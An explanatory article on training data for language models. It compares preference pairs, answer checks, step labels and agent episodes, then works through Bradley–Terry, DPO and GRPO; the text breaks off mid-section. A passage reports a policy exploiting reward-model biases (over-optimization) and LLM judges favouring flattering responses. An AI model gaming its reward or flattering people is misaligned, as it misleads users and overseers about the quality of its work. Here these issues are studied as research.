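# Answer Checks, Step Labels and Agent Episodes Compared with Preference Data for Training Language Models

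## What does each kind of training record contain?

A large language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers train it in stages, starting with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token over a huge body of text, mostly from the web. A pretrained model can continue a text, but it makes a poor assistant. Nathan Lambert gives an example in the RLHF Book (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback. Llama 3.1 405B, a pretrained model from Meta, was given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was" and produced George W. Bush's name, then the governor of Florida, then a series of lines resembling fragments of an online almanac. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training the same model further, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

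Post-training is all training after pretraining. It uses records that either show a good response or give feedback on a response, and a single model is usually trained on several kinds. In Lambert's summary, the Tülu 3 recipe starts with about a million prompts with example responses, then uses about a million preference pairs (two responses to one prompt, with a label for the better one), and ends with about ten thousand prompts whose answers a program can check.

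### Policies, rollouts and rewards

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a score and adjusts. Its central term is the policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each state. Lambert's simplest example is a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. An episode is a series of these choices, each of which changes the temperature for the next one.

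For a language model, the state is the prompt x, the action is the whole response y, and the policy is the model itself, written π(y | x), the probability of y given x. The model writes one token at a time, so this probability is the product of each token's probability given the text before it. A rollout is a prompt together with one response sampled from the policy. The reward r(x, y) is a number that grades the rollout, and training tries to raise the average reward over many prompts and sampled responses. The reward can come from a reward model, a second model usually trained on preference pairs to predict a score, or from a few lines of code.

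In the usual setup for chat models, the response has no effect on the next prompt, so each rollout consists of a single action. An agent, meaning a language model that calls tools and acts on the results, takes many actions in a rollout, and each one changes the situation for the next.

Post-training uses records in two basic ways. The simpler is imitation, or supervised fine-tuning, in which the record holds a prompt and a target response, and training raises the probability of every token in the target. In reinforcement, the model being trained writes its own response, a person, program or reward model scores it, and training makes that response more or less likely. Unlike imitation, reinforcement can therefore train the model away from a bad response.

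*On-Policy Distillation*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares imitation and reinforcement to two ways of learning chess. Imitation is like watching a grandmaster, whose every move is strong but comes in a position that a novice seldom reaches. Similarly, a model that makes a mistake early in a long solution soon has to continue from text unlike any of its examples. Reinforcement is like playing without a coach. The player gets feedback on their own games, but learns only who won. In the article's arithmetic example, a model answers 21, and the grade shows only that the answer is wrong, not whether the model made a mistake in the order of operations or in the sums.

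Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that for tone, politeness and safety there is rarely a single correct response to imitate, and that people often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one.

### One problem, four records

*PROCESSBENCH* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains a problem short enough to follow through all four kinds of record. The task is to find the integer n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. The answer is 152. Subtracting 360° from 568° leaves 208°, and cosine has the same value at θ and at 360° − θ, so cos 208° = cos 152°. No other n works, because cosine falls steadily from 0° to 180°.

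The solution in the published item comes from Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, and it is wrong. It has five steps, numbered from 0:

- Step 0: cosine repeats every 360°.
- Step 1: 568° − 360° = 208°, so cos 568° = cos 208°.
- Step 2: cos θ = cos(180° − θ), so cos 208° = cos(−28°).
- Step 3: cos(−θ) = cos θ, so cos(−28°) = cos 28°.
- Step 4: n = 28.

The rule in step 2 is false because it omits a minus sign. The correct rule is cos(180° − θ) = −cos θ. The value of cos 568° is about −0.883, while cos 28° is about +0.883.

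| Record | Fields | Contents for this problem |
|---|---|---|
| Preference pair | prompt, chosen, rejected | the problem; a solution ending in 152; the Qwen solution ending in 28 |
| Answer check | data source, prompt, subject, scoring rule, reference answer, bookkeeping | the problem, with 152 as the reference answer |
| First-error label | id, generator, problem, steps, final_answer_correct, label | math-22; Qwen2-7B-Instruct; the problem; the five steps; false; 2 |
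| Agent episode | task, tools, states, actions, observations, terminal check, result | the problem, a calculator, five actions, a comparison with 152, and a pass |

Only the first-error record is a published item. The other three are constructed examples, with fields modelled on those in current training software.

**The preference pair.** A preference record has three fields, according to *Dataset formats and types*, part of the documentation for Hugging Face's training library, TRL. None of them holds the correct answer or a reason for the choice. If both solutions had ended in 28, a labeller could still have chosen the tidier one, and the documentation warns that the two responses in a pair can both be good or both be bad.

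A single preference label can have several possible explanations, as in an example that Liu and colleagues take from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several language models. Asked who the South African president is, Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, said this was correct as of its last update, and advised checking a recent source. The person preferred GPT-4's response. They may have valued its accuracy, its full sentences or its caveat, but the record's three fields don't show which. Developers usually fit a reward model to many such pairs with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that converts the difference between two responses' scores into the probability that a person prefers one to the other.

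**The answer check.** In *Prepare Data (Parquet) for Post-Training*, a page from the manual of verl, another training library, the record pairs a question with a reference answer and a note that a rule does the scoring. It contains no response, because the policy supplies one during training. A program then extracts the final answer from the response, compares it with the reference answer, 152, and returns 1 or 0. To make extraction easier, the manual's example adds to each question an instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer after four hash marks.

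The Qwen solution scores 0. A solution with perfect trigonometry and an error in its last line would also score 0, while a lucky guess of 152 would score 1. The record is coarse but reusable. Trainers can use it to grade any number of rollouts, including those of a much better policy later in training, whereas a preference label applies only to the two responses compared. Methods such as GRPO (group relative policy optimization) rely on this reuse because they sample several responses to the same prompt and score each against the others.

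**The first-error label.** Human experts read the Qwen solution and marked the earliest faulty step; they would have entered −1 if they had found no fault. Zheng and colleagues built ProcessBench to test models that look for errors, but a training record of this kind needs much the same fields. The label 2 means that steps 0 and 1 are sound and step 2 is not. Steps 3 and 4 have no verdict, because annotators could argue at length over whether to call a step correct when it builds on an error. Step 3, for example, is true in itself, since cos(−28°) equals cos 28°, but it uses a value that was already wrong.

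Hugging Face's format for step data instead gives each step a true-or-false label. One of its examples reaches the wrong conclusion that 9.11 is larger than 9.8, and both the faulty comparison and the conclusion that follows from it are labeled "false". Two datasets of step labels can therefore agree on where the first mistake is but label every step after it differently.

**The agent episode.** Here the policy has a calculator. Before training, the stored record is again only a task. NVIDIA's documentation for NeMo Gym, a library of training environments, lists the input messages, an optional set of tools, an optional expected answer, and a reference that routes the task to the server providing the tools and the reward. The episode comes into being when the policy acts. A short one might run like this:

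| Calculator mode | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| radians | compute cos(568) | −0.80905 |
| radians | switch to degrees | mode is now degrees |
| degrees | compute cos(568) | −0.88295 |
| degrees | compute arccos(−0.88295) | 152.000 |
| degrees | submit 152 | episode ends |

The state at each row is the conversation so far plus the calculator's mode. The terminal check, a test applied to the episode's final state, compares 152 with the expected answer and returns 1. The policy chose the actions and the calculator produced the observations. The RLHF Book makes the same division when it gives the probability of an episode as the product of the starting state's probability, the policy's probability for each action, and the environment's probability for each resulting state. Training changes only the policy's probabilities.

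The agent made a mistake at first because the calculator was set to radians, and then recovered. If an editor kept only the last three rows, the record would be correct and tidier, but it would not show the recovery.

Some of these records can be converted into others by deleting information. TRL has functions that convert a preference pair into an imitation example by dropping the rejected response, and others that reduce step-labelled data to plain prompts and completions. It has no function that produces step labels from any other type. To add those labels, a person or another procedure has to go back to the solution and find the error.

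### Sorting records by what can be checked

Sorted by subject, all four records would fall under mathematics. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 150 public studies and system reports, proposes sorting by what can be checked instead. It observes that datasets are usually named after a domain, although the learning signal depends on the form of checking. By that standard, an exam problem with a reference answer is closer to a programming task with unit tests than to the same exam problem with a mark on its faulty step.

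The survey bases its sorting on what it calls a "verification contract", which has three classes. In the programmatic class, a program can check the result by putting an answer into a standard form and comparing it, running code, or verifying a proof in a formal language such as Lean. This makes large datasets feasible, but according to Li and colleagues, a pass certifies little beyond the final product. It does not establish that the method was sound or would work on a slightly different problem.

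The environmental class covers tasks in which the model acts on something that changes in response, such as a website, an operating system, a set of tools or a code repository. Success depends on the state those actions produce. According to the survey, developers often store episodes as clean examples of success for imitation, cutting the failed actions and retries that could show which action mattered.

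Judgment-required records are for tasks that no fixed procedure can grade, as in much medical advice, factual writing and safety. A person or a model judges the output, often against a written list of criteria. Li and colleagues treat the judge as part of the data. If a release leaves out the judge's identity, instructions or criteria, an apparent improvement in the model may only reflect a better fit to that judge's tastes.

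The survey separately classifies feedback by whether it enters at the final answer, a single step, a state-action transition (one action and the change it causes), or the full episode. In the cosine example, the comparison with 152 enters at the final answer and the label 2 at a step. A score for switching the calculator to degrees would enter at a transition, and the terminal check grades the whole episode. The class of feedback and its entry point can vary independently. For example, Lean can check each step of a formal proof automatically, while the step label on the Qwen solution needed expert readers.

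Preference pairs fit this scheme less well than the other three records do. They belong in the judgment class, but the survey describes that class using records that include criteria, evidence and details of the judge, and an ordinary pair has none of these. In the usual setup for chat models, a prompt and its response count as a complete episode, so a preference arguably enters at the full episode, though none of the four entry points is designed for comparing two episodes. The survey puts the classic preference datasets in an appendix as precedents. This is reasonable for a work about reasoning data, but it is a poor indication of how much preference data matters in post-training generally.

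This classification comes from one survey, and Li and colleagues present it as a reporting framework whose fields will need updating as research advances. A record can also combine classes. According to the survey, the test that ends an agent's episode may be a set of unit tests, a grader or a judge, so an environmental record can end with a programmatic check or a judgment. The calculator episode ends with a programmatic check, the same comparison with 152 used in the plain answer check. A developer could even use that comparison to label the preference pair, by marking whichever solution passes as "chosen". The result would have the three fields of a preference record but would not record any person's preference.

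## What does a preference between two responses tell the model?

The Bradley–Terry model, the usual way to turn preference labels into scores, comes from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry.

### From a choice to a score

Suppose every response has a positive strength s, and its chance of winning a comparison is its share of the two strengths:

P(a beats b) = s(a) / (s(a) + s(b))

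A neural network can output any number, including a negative one, so developers set s = exp(r), where r is the response's score. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r(a)) leaves

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 1 gives a 73% chance of winning, a lead of 2 gives 88%, and 3 gives 95%. Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way.

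Training a reward model means searching for scores that would have made the recorded choices likely. For each pair, the loss to be reduced is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

In the cosine problem, the chosen solution ends in 152 and the rejected one in 28. If the reward model scores them equally, the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the chosen solution scores 2 points higher, and rises to 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. The loss keeps falling as the chosen solution's lead grows but never reaches zero, so one label can't determine how large the lead should be. That information comes from disagreement, when people sometimes choose a over b and sometimes b over a.

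Adding 10 to the score of every response to the cosine problem changes none of the predicted probabilities or losses, because the 10s cancel in r(a) − r(b). Scores of 3 and 1 therefore fit the label as well as scores of −7 and −9. Liu and colleagues note that only differences in reward are identifiable from pairs, so no amount of preference data can establish what score a response needs to pass. If both solutions in a pair ended in the wrong answer 28, a reward model could give them 3 and 1 and fit the label well, while an answer check would give both 0.

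This matters more for deciding whether the best available response is good enough to use than for training, because in training the policy only has to learn which responses to a prompt are better than others.

### Two routes from pairs to a policy

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used human choices to train a reward model, which then supplied the reward for training agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. A person watched two clips of the agent, each a second or two long, and picked the better one, called them equal, or declined to compare them. The reward model learned to predict these choices while a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trained the agent on the predicted reward. The agent's new behaviour supplied more clips to compare. A tie counted as half a win for each clip. The researchers assumed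 that people answer at random 10% of the time, since they sometimes make mistakes even when the choice is obvious. Adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the predicted choices, so the researchers normalised the rewards to an average of zero.

For a language model, developers usually build the reward model from a pretrained model by replacing its output layer with one that produces a single number. They then train the policy to maximize

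average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The reference policy π_ref is normally the model before this stage of training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the reference policy's, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. They began with a known result, that the policy which maximizes the objective above is

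π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Each response starts from its old probability, and its score multiplies that up or down. Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopelessly expensive. But the formula can be solved for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it is a constant of the kind that cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. What remains is a loss containing nothing but the policy's own probabilities:

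DPO loss = −log σ(β log(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)))

Direct preference optimization (DPO) minimizes this loss on a stored set of pairs, without sampling from the policy during training. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or improved on the response quality of reinforcement learning in summarization and single-turn dialogue.

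The DPO loss depends only on how much training changes the ratio between the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. This ratio grows fourfold if the chosen response's probability doubles and the rejected one's halves. It also grows fourfold if the chosen response's probability falls to a half of its old value and the rejected one's to an eighth. The loss is the same in both cases, but in the second the policy has become less likely to write the response that the person picked.

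### The same labels can fit opposite goals

In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) prove that training on preferences can end far from the best available policy, even with unlimited data and computing power and a labeller who compares any two responses on request without error. Their result does not depend on stale data, meaning judgements of old responses made before the policy changed. Researchers often blame stale data for failures seen in practice, including chosen responses losing probability.

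Their simplified model of post-training assumes that a pretrained model already contains a set S of strategies for answering queries, and that post-training changes only which strategy it uses for which query. The pretrained model can't distinguish between all queries, so it has to use the same strategy for some different ones. In the simplest case, it uses one default strategy for every query. The following numbers fit their three-query example. Each utility is the true value of a strategy's response, and the rank points are 2 for the best response to a query, 1 for the next and 0 for the worst.

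| Strategy | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Total utility | Rank points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Backtracking | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3 |
| Guessing | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Backtracking, which means stopping to recheck or redo earlier steps, loses a little on easy queries but gains on the hard one. It has the highest total but doesn't come first on any query. Standard preference training in this setting amounts to the Borda count, a voting rule that adds up rank points, and it ranks the direct strategy first. A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to all nine comparisons gives the same winner, with scores of about 0.47 for direct, 0 for backtracking and −0.47 for guessing.

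A better algorithm wouldn't help. If backtracking's three utilities were 0.1 instead of 0.9, every comparison would come out the same, but backtracking would total only 0.3 and direct really would be the best choice. Since the labels are identical, any method that gets one case right must get the other wrong.

The general theorem covers every pretrained model and every training algorithm that uses only noiseless preferences. For each combination there is some goal on which the best reachable model has an average utility at least on the order of √|S| times that of the trained one, written Ω(√|S|). The proof works by choosing the goal late:

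1. Sort the queries into k groups, mixed so thoroughly that no reachable model can separate them. Queries in group 1 rank strategy 1 first, those in group 2 rank strategy 2 first, and so on.
2. Train on these rankings. Wherever the model treats queries alike, it has to divide its choices among k favourites, so at least one favourite gets a probability of 1/k or less.
3. Now fix the utilities. Make that neglected favourite worth almost 1 to its own group, and make all strategies worth about 1/|S| to everyone else, with tiny differences that preserve the rankings.

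The trained model averages roughly 1/|S| + 1/k² per query, while a model that always used the neglected favourite would average about 1/k. With 100 strategies and 10 groups, these averages are about 0.02 and 0.1.

The result requires far more possible queries than strategies or internal representations, which is realistic. It holds even if utilities lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1 for each query. A more debatable assumption is that post-training only redirects abilities the model already has. The theorem is also a worst-case result, so it guarantees that a bad goal exists for any method, but a developer can't use it to tell whether their own goal is one of the bad ones. By contrast, reinforcement learning on the utilities themselves, or even on noisy measurements of them, would reach the best model in the limit.

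Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, reach a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. They compare two models. The first removes a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100. The second improves the wording on two other prompts, and each improvement is worth 0.2. Counting wins favors the second model two to one. The choice matters only if a model can't improve on all three prompts at once, so they tested whether real training forces such trade-offs by following 100 validation examples through a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than at the start.

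### Do annotators dislike backtracking?

Backtracking is a plausible real example of the strategy that never comes first. Zhao and colleagues examined solutions by DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length, and found that most of the backtracking corrected no error. Still, models that backtrack seem to be more resilient. In a small test, the researchers inserted the word "not" after every 100 tokens of a model's reasoning. Accuracy fell from 40% to 28% for an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model but stayed at 56% for a version trained on R1's reasoning.

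They then tested whether preference labels would discourage backtracking. They took 50 questions from MATH, a set of competition problems, and 50 from LiveBench, a broader benchmark, and sampled ten responses to each from Gemini 2.0 Flash. They paired a correct response that backtracked with a correct response to the same question that didn't. Gemini 2.0 Pro then labelled the pairs in place of a human annotator. They gave it either standard labelling instructions, which include a warning against "overly long or rambling answers", or a short prompt asking which solution was better.

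| Pairs compared | Instructions | LiveBench: backtracking / direct | MATH: backtracking / direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest backtracking, shortest direct | Standard | 41% / 52% | 22% / 78% |
| Longest backtracking, shortest direct | Short | 30% / 70% | 6% / 94% |
| Shortest of each | Standard | 44% / 56% | 28% / 72% |
| Shortest of each | Short | 30% / 70% | 22% / 78% |

The direct solution wins in every row. On MATH, the margin is large even between the shortest solutions of each kind, so length alone doesn't explain it. But on LiveBench with standard instructions, the lead is small enough to be due to chance in a sample of 50 questions.

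The judge's choices are sensible, because the tidier solution usually is better when both answers are right. This makes the problem hard to fix by finding better annotators. But the test leaves out pairs in which backtracking rescued an answer that the direct solution got wrong, and those pairs would push training toward backtracking. A program that picked winners by checking the final answer would call every pair in this test a tie. Zhao and colleagues didn't train a policy on the labels. They showed that a model judge penalizes unnecessary backtracking, which is one of the two ingredients in the three-query example. How often the other ingredient occurs in real preference data remains an open question.

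### Recovering the strength of a preference

The theorem assumes that the labeller always makes the same choice between the same two responses. If the choice varies, the share of wins indicates how much better one response is than the other. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, estimate this share by comparing a response with a fixed reference response many times. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a response that wins 73% of the time scores 1 point above the reference, and one that wins 88% of the time scores 2 points above it. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then use these scores. The number of human comparisons needed depends on how complicated the reward function is and doesn't grow with the number of rollouts.

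Their guarantee holds only if the rule connecting score gaps to win rates is known in advance. Wang and colleagues prove that the best policy can be impossible to identify if the rule is unknown or if the labels contain no noise. Without the rule, win rates of 60% and 70% show which score gap is bigger, but not whether it is twice as big. *Sign-SZPO* (2025), which proposes a training method for an unknown rule, notes that most existing methods, including DPO, assume a known one.

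Preference labels may not be enough even when the rule that produces them is known. Zhao and colleagues return to the original formula, s(a) / (s(a) + s(b)), and let strength equal utility instead of its exponential. Utilities of 0.9 and 0.1 then give a 90% win rate, and so do 0.09 and 0.01. The labels show the ratios of utilities within a query but not how much the query matters, and the worst-case loss grows to the order of |S|. The exponential version avoids this problem because the unknown quantity is a constant added to all of a query's scores, which is harmless, rather than a multiplier.

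People's choices may not follow the exponential version either. Whitfill and Slocum observe that removing a spelling mistake and removing a dangerous medical claim might each make a response win nearly every time, so the two improvements would look equal if measured by win rate. They asked five labellers how much they would pay for the better response in over 25,000 pairs. The amounts clustered more tightly around the middle than Bradley–Terry implies. Giving an amount took the labellers about 6–10% longer than choosing a response.

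Whitfill and Slocum found that training on these amounts changed which comparisons the model got right much more than how many. Their model ranked 51.6% of held-out pairs correctly, and a model trained with DPO ranked 51.1% correctly. When the pairs were weighted by what people would pay, their model scored 56.7% and the DPO model 52.8%. The DPO model did better on pairs that differed only in style.

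Disagreement between people raises a related problem. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, suppose that each user follows Bradley–Terry with their own utilities between 0 and 1, choosing a over b with probability σ(k(u(a) − u(b))). The larger k is, the more reliably people choose what they like better. If each user gives one comparison, every method can fall short of the best average utility by a factor of

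(k / 2) · (1 + exp(−k)) / (1 − exp(−k))

This factor is 1.08 for k = 1 and about 5 for k = 10. It doesn't grow with the number of possible responses, so noise removes the worst of the problem. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mixture of responses that no other mixture beats on average, achieves this factor. Standard reward-model training and DPO can do much worse, and their losses may grow exponentially in k when the policy has to stay near its reference.

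In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) extend the guarantee to overlapping groups of users by letting the policy respond differently to each. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite response and the policy is allowed to give it, the factor for that group approaches 1. They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person. The factor for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning.

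Zhao and colleagues suggest two changes to the labels. The first is to have annotators declare a tie unless one response is clearly better. In the three-query example, suppose that gaps under 0.2 count as ties. Backtracking then ties with direct on queries 1 and 2 and with guessing on query 3, and it wins its other three comparisons. If a tie counts as half a win, backtracking ranks first with 4.5 points, ahead of direct with 3 and guessing with 1.5. If backtracking's utilities were 0.1, direct would rank first. Allowing ties therefore separates two cases that strict rankings could not. However, the method depends on a sensible threshold, and they recommend it only for tasks where coarse grades such as success and failure are enough.

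The other option is to collect some actual scores. Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (2019), in *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain*, studied elections in which the organizer sees each voter's full ranking of m candidates and can also ask how much particular candidates are worth to that voter. About log² m questions per voter are enough to keep the winner's total value within a constant factor of the best. The organizer uses them to find where the value drops sharply in each ranking, repeatedly halving the search range. This works even if the answers are wrong by a constant factor.

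In the analogy with post-training, queries are the voters and strategies are the candidates, so each query needs log² |S| scores. Ignoring constants and using base-2 logarithms, that is about 100 scores for 1,000 strategies, but 16 for 16 strategies, which is as many as scoring them all. The result is also about choosing a single winner, as in the three-query example. It is still a strong argument for adding a few scores to a large set of preferences.

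### What reward models learn by accident

All the theory above assumes that the reward model learns what people value, but it may instead learn features that happen to accompany the chosen responses. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested for this by having a language model rewrite responses to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as length or jargon, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Four reward models, three commercial language models and human judges then compared the responses in each pair, using 100 queries for each feature.

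The models chose the version with a list or similar structure 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. People largely shared the preference for structure. But the reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs involving jargon, and they did equally badly on those involving vague answers. Language-model judges preferred the flattering version about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people, while the reward models chose it no more often than people did. Developers who use language models to label their pairs therefore have more reason to worry about flattery than the results for these reward models suggest.

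Some of the bias starts in the training data. In 2,500 of the pairs used to train the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that annotators had chosen the structured response 65.5% of the time when only one was structured, and the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one contained it. This slight preference for jargon seems to have become much stronger in the trained models. Adding examples in which the exaggerated response loses reduced the models' average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, mostly because of improvements on jargon and vagueness, but disagreement on flattery rose from 40.6% to 44.4%.

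Reinforcement learning makes such errors more harmful because it searches for whatever scores highest. The score keeps rising after the responses have stopped improving, which is called over-optimization. Suppose two responses are equally good, but the reward model gives one an extra point for its bullet list. With β = 0.5, the formula for the best policy multiplies that response's relative probability by exp(2), or about 7. With β = 0.1, the factor is exp(10), or about 22,000.

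A higher β therefore limits the damage, but it also limits real improvement. It keeps the policy close to the kind of responses the reward model was trained on, where the reward model's scores are more reliable. As another remedy, Christiano and colleagues kept collecting comparisons of the agent's latest behaviour, so that people could mark down a trick soon after the agent found it. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it can pick up the same biases because it targets the same optimum and learns from the same pairs.

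### Judgments without a written rule

Christiano and colleagues wanted a method for tasks where people can recognize good behaviour but can't demonstrate it or define it in code. One example was a backflip by a simulated robot. A backflip is hard to define in terms of joint angles and speeds, but people can easily see which of two clips looks more like one. The robot learned it from about an hour of human feedback. In their more standard tasks, contractors worked from a description of one or two sentences and took three to five seconds per comparison. On some of these tasks, agents trained on people's choices outperformed agents trained on the true reward, possibly because people gave credit for partial progress that the true reward ignored.

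Much of what people want from a language model is, like the backflip, hard to specify in a program. Nobody has a program that can tell whether a letter of condolence sounds sincere, and a written rubric covers only the qualities its author thought to include. Preferences are useful even in mathematics. If two solutions to the cosine problem both end in 152, the answer check gives each of them 1 and can't distinguish between them, but a reader can still choose the one that explains why cos 208° equals cos 152°.

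## How does a program's verdict on an answer become a training signal?

An answer check doesn't measure how well a solution is explained, but a computer can run it on millions of responses with little compute. Researchers call training on its verdicts reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) traces the idea to two projects from 2024, DeepSeekMath and Tülu 3. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trace it further back to program synthesis, where researchers were checking model-written programs against known results by 2018.

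DeepSeek-R1 made the approach famous in 2025. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a self-published book about the author's own training runs, summarizes how DeepSeek built it. The company first trained the model to imitate a small set of long solutions, then used reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. It collected the best responses from the resulting model, used them for another round of imitation training, and ran reinforcement learning again.

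### What a pass certifies

*BV-Blend* (2026), a paper on making this kind of training more stable, describes a mathematics check that extracts the final answer, normalizes it, and tests whether it is equivalent to the reference. Suppose a solution to the cosine problem has "n = 152.0°" after the four hash marks. The program extracts this text, then normalizes it by removing the "n =" and the degree sign and changing 152.0 to 152, which matches the reference.

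A plain text comparison would reject 304/2 if the reference answer were written as 152. Tao and colleagues describe more capable checkers that parse the answer into a symbolic expression, simplify it and compare it with the reference using algebra software. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls the method simple but brittle, because a correct answer in an unexpected format can fail. It lists format rewards as a common addition, which give extra points for laying out the response in the format the program requires. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) leaves them out on the grounds that they can hinder exploration.

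A pass means that the extracted answer matches the stored reference under the program's rules. The check doesn't test whether the stored reference, 152, is correct. A new version of the extraction code can change the verdict on an old response, so Li and colleagues recommend that developers publish the version along with the data.

For code, the task might be to write a function that takes any angle d and returns the whole number n from 0 to 180 for which cos n° = cos d°. The trainer runs the function in a sandbox, an isolated environment with a time limit, and compares its outputs with stored ones. Three unit tests might check that the function returns 152 for 568, 90 for 90 and 40 for 400. A function built on the Qwen solution's false rule would pass the last two tests but fail the first, returning 28. Without that first test, the faulty function would have passed. A pass therefore shows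 only that the function works on the tested inputs.

A formal proof needs more preparation, because someone first has to translate the problem into Lean's language, for example as the statement that 152 is the only whole number of degrees from 0 to 180 with the same cosine as 568 degrees. The policy writes a proof, and Lean expands it into a complete chain of small inferences. Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, checks each inference against the rules of Lean's logic. Step 2 of the Qwen solution would fail this check, because no valid inference leads to a false rule. The trainer also has to reject proofs that contain Lean's placeholder for a missing argument or that add assumptions.

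When Lean's kernel accepts a proof, it certifies that the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, which is a much stronger guarantee than a matching answer provides. But the kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement is a faithful translation of the original problem. If the formal statement were only that cos 152° equals cos 568°, the kernel would accept a proof that never considers any other n.

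Failures are harder to interpret, because a response can fail before the program checks its answer. Verma trained a model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The first run limited responses to 256 tokens, which cut off every response, so none could earn credit for a correct answer. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, about 3% of responses were cut off and the reward rose to 2.96 out of roughly 3.

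### From verdicts to an update

GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, turns verdicts into an update by comparing a group of rollouts on the same problem. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect, and that network is usually about as large as the policy. GRPO needs no second network. Its baseline is the group's average reward:

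advantage of rollout i = (reward of rollout i − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the policy writes eight solutions to the cosine problem and two of them end in 152. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so the mean is 0.25. Each right solution is 0.75 above the mean and each wrong one is 0.25 below it. The standard deviation is

√((2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) / 8) = √0.1875 = 0.433

The right solutions therefore get an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and the wrong ones get −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. *Reasoning Arena* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this version of the formula. Software that divides by 7 instead of 8 inside the square root would give +1.62 and −0.54.

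Training then makes the tokens of the right solutions more likely and those of the wrong solutions less likely. To keep one batch from changing the policy too much, GRPO borrows a limit from PPO. Let ρ be a token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability when the policy sampled it. For each token, training maximizes the smaller of

ρ × advantage and clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) × advantage

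where clip replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearer end of the range. If a token had a probability of 0.30, the incentive to raise it in a right solution ends at 0.36, and the incentive to lower it in a wrong solution ends at 0.24.

Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. In the Qwen solution, the correct subtraction 568° − 360° = 208° gets −0.58, the same as the false rule that follows it. Averaging over the group partly corrects for this. If all eight solutions begin with the same subtraction, its two advantages of +1.73 and six of −0.58 roughly cancel. The false rule appears only in wrong solutions, so its probability falls. With enough rollouts, verdicts on final answers can therefore teach the policy something about individual steps.

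GRPO also discards information. A check establishes whether a response is right or wrong, but GRPO uses only how the response scored relative to the rest of its group. Adding 10 to every reward in a group, or doubling every reward, leaves the advantages unchanged. An added constant also has no effect in the Bradley–Terry formula, and *DeepSeekMath* presents group-relative scoring as a good match for reward models because they usually learn from comparisons.

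The original method also includes a KL penalty, which *Reasoning Curriculum* drops to encourage exploration. Dropping the penalty is easier to justify with an answer check than with a reward model, because comparing an answer with 152 works equally well when the solution is unfamiliar, as long as the program can find the answer.

### Problems that are too easy or too hard

The advantages depend on how many of the eight rollouts pass:

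| Right rollouts | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

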